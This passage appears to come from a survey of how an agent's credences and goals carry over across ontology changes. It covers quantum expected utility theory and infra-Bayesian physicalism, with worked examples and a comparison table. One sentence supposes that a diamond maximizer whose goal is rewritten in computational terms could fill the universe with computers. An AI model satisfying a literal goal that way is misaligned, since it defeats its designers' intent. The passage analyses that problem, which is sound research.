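### Expected utility with quantum events

Some decision theorists have given up the Boolean algebra altogether. In *Non-Classical Expected Utility Theory*, Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky replace it with a more general structure, an *ortholattice*. It still has "and", "or" and "not", and "A or not A" is still always true, but the distributive law may fail.

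An act, in their theory, is a bet on the outcome of one measurement. If the measurement has outcomes a₁, a₂ and so on, and the bet pays f(i) units of utility for outcome aᵢ, its value is

Σ μ(aᵢ) f(i),

where μ(aᵢ) is the agent's credence in that outcome. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in "up" and 0.6 in "right" values a bet that pays 10 for "up" at 7, and one that pays 10 for "right" at 6. No measurement has the outcome "up and right", so the theory contains no bet on it.

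Danilov, Lambert-Mogiliansky and Vergopoulos (2016), in *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical(quantum) uncertainty*, develop a version for Hilbert spaces that includes learning. A *belief operator* D, a matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1, replaces the probability function. The sum of a matrix's diagonal entries is its trace, Tr. The agent's credence in an event with projection P is Tr(PD). After a measurement shows that the event has occurred, her new belief operator is

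D′ = PDP / Tr(PDP).

They show that an agent must update in this way if her tastes stay stable and her choices after learning are to agree with her earlier ones. Suppose she is certain that an electron's spin is up, and then a horizontal measurement gives "right". Her credence in "up" falls from 1 to 1/2. Conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1, but here the measurement has both changed the electron and given her information about it.

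Danilov and colleagues are mainly interested in human psychology. Physicians' diagnoses can depend on the order in which they receive information, and a quantum model of their beliefs can reproduce this without assuming a cognitive bias. Danilov and colleagues give their agent a single Hilbert space that never changes. Their theorem about learning also assumes a fixed space, so it does not cover a change from a classical algebra to a quantum one.

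One can still ask how much of a classical agent's credences would fit into a belief operator. Suppose the agent started with these:

| | Right | Left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Down | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

A belief operator with credence u in "up" and r in "right" exists exactly when

(2u − 1)² + (2r − 1)² ≤ 1.

Here the left side is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, so the agent can keep both totals. The 0.4 in the corner of the table has no counterpart. The totals don't determine D, because belief operators that agree on them can assign different probabilities to spin along a third direction. If the agent had been certain of both "up" and "right", the left side would be 2, and it would have to give up at least one of these certainties, but the theory doesn't specify which.

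The ortholattice version is too permissive here. If the ortholattice contains only the four results, the always-true event and the always-false event, then u and r can take any pair of values. The agent could therefore remain certain of both, which quantum mechanics rules out.

The change affects the agent's goal much as it affects its credences. A utility for "up" alone carries over as a bet on the vertical measurement, but no act corresponds to its actual goal, an electron that is both up and right. The theory can evaluate a substitute, such as measuring the vertical spin and then the horizontal spin, but only after someone has chosen it.

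The theory of Danilov and colleagues treats isotopes correctly but trivially. One of its axioms requires the agent to be indifferent between two bets if one splits the events of the other without changing the prizes. This agrees with the defaults for refinements, except that the finer events were in the agent's model all along. The theory adds nothing for simultaneity. An observer can work out the order of two events in every frame at once, so the propositions about different frames form an ordinary Boolean algebra.

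### Goals about computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, defines goals in terms of which computations the universe runs. Every ontology of physics is supposed to share these facts, so a goal doesn't have to be translated each time the ontology changes. Kosoy explains the theory in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

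*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets each hypothesis cover both computations and physical states. The physical states may be arrangements of particles in one hypothesis and quantum states in another. An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. The agent's loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends on those computations.

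Suppose an agent wants a particular chess program to finish a game against itself. The program might run on a machine that one hypothesis describes as classical particles and another describes as a quantum system. The goal applies under both hypotheses without a map between particles and quantum states, because both can describe the program's computations. AIXI's hypotheses lack this shared vocabulary.

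An "infra-Bayesian" agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions and judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. The bridge transform requires such sets because, with ordinary probability distributions, it counts almost every program as running all the time.

The agent's prior already includes hypotheses with different ontologies, so it doesn't carry credences over from an old model to a new one. Moving from classical to quantum physics is an ordinary change of belief. The agent's goal stays the same because it never referred to the physical states.

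This helps only if the goal is about computations, and a goal about carbon atoms is not, either before or after the discovery of isotopes. If the designers rewrote it as "run the program that describes a diamond", a computer simulation might satisfy it, and the diamond maximizer could fill the universe with computers. The theory suits goals about minds better, provided that a mind is a computation, which philosophers dispute.

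Simultaneity disappears from such a goal instead of being translated. On the underlying view, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes it, a thing exists if the universe instantiates the right computation anywhere and in any way. The child in the distant galaxy therefore counts whether or not she has been born "now", which amounts to Bayesian Investor's option of ignoring dates of birth.

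*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* outlines a computationalist interpretation of quantum mechanics, with examples and theorems about what an agent should believe and value under it. The paper calls the framework itself "still somewhat tentative". These results are about an agent whose goal already refers to computations, and they don't show how to turn "an electron that is up and right" into such a goal. It also remains a conjecture that the bridge transform, applied to realistic physics, would pick out the computations that people care about.

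The original theory also includes the monotonicity principle, a restriction which implies that running an additional computation can never make an outcome worse by the agent's standards. This seems to conflict with ordinary human preferences, since most people would prefer that a computation amounting to a mind in agony not run. The 2025 post explores a version of the theory without this principle.

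### Results on the three changes

The last column of the table lists what each theory has its own rule for carrying over.

| Theory | Isotopes | Simultaneity | Spin | Carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State spaces ordered by vocabulary | Fits | Needs a preferred frame | Fails | Neither, though it supplies a map |
| AGM with awareness | Fits | Needs a preferred frame | Fails | Beliefs, without degrees |
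| Shadow propositions | Fits | Fails | Fails | Credences |
| Partial states | Fits | Treats the frame as an unknown fact | Fails | Neither |
| Williamson's language change | Fits | Needs outside information | Fails | Credences |
| Change of dimensions | Adds a dimension | Identifies the change, without a translation | Outside the case study | Neither |
| Expected utility with quantum events | Fits, if the finer events were there already | Adds nothing | Works only after the change | Both, within one fixed algebra |
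| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | No rule for a goal about atoms | Drops "now" from the goal | No rule for a goal about spin | Goals about computations; credences come from a fixed prior |
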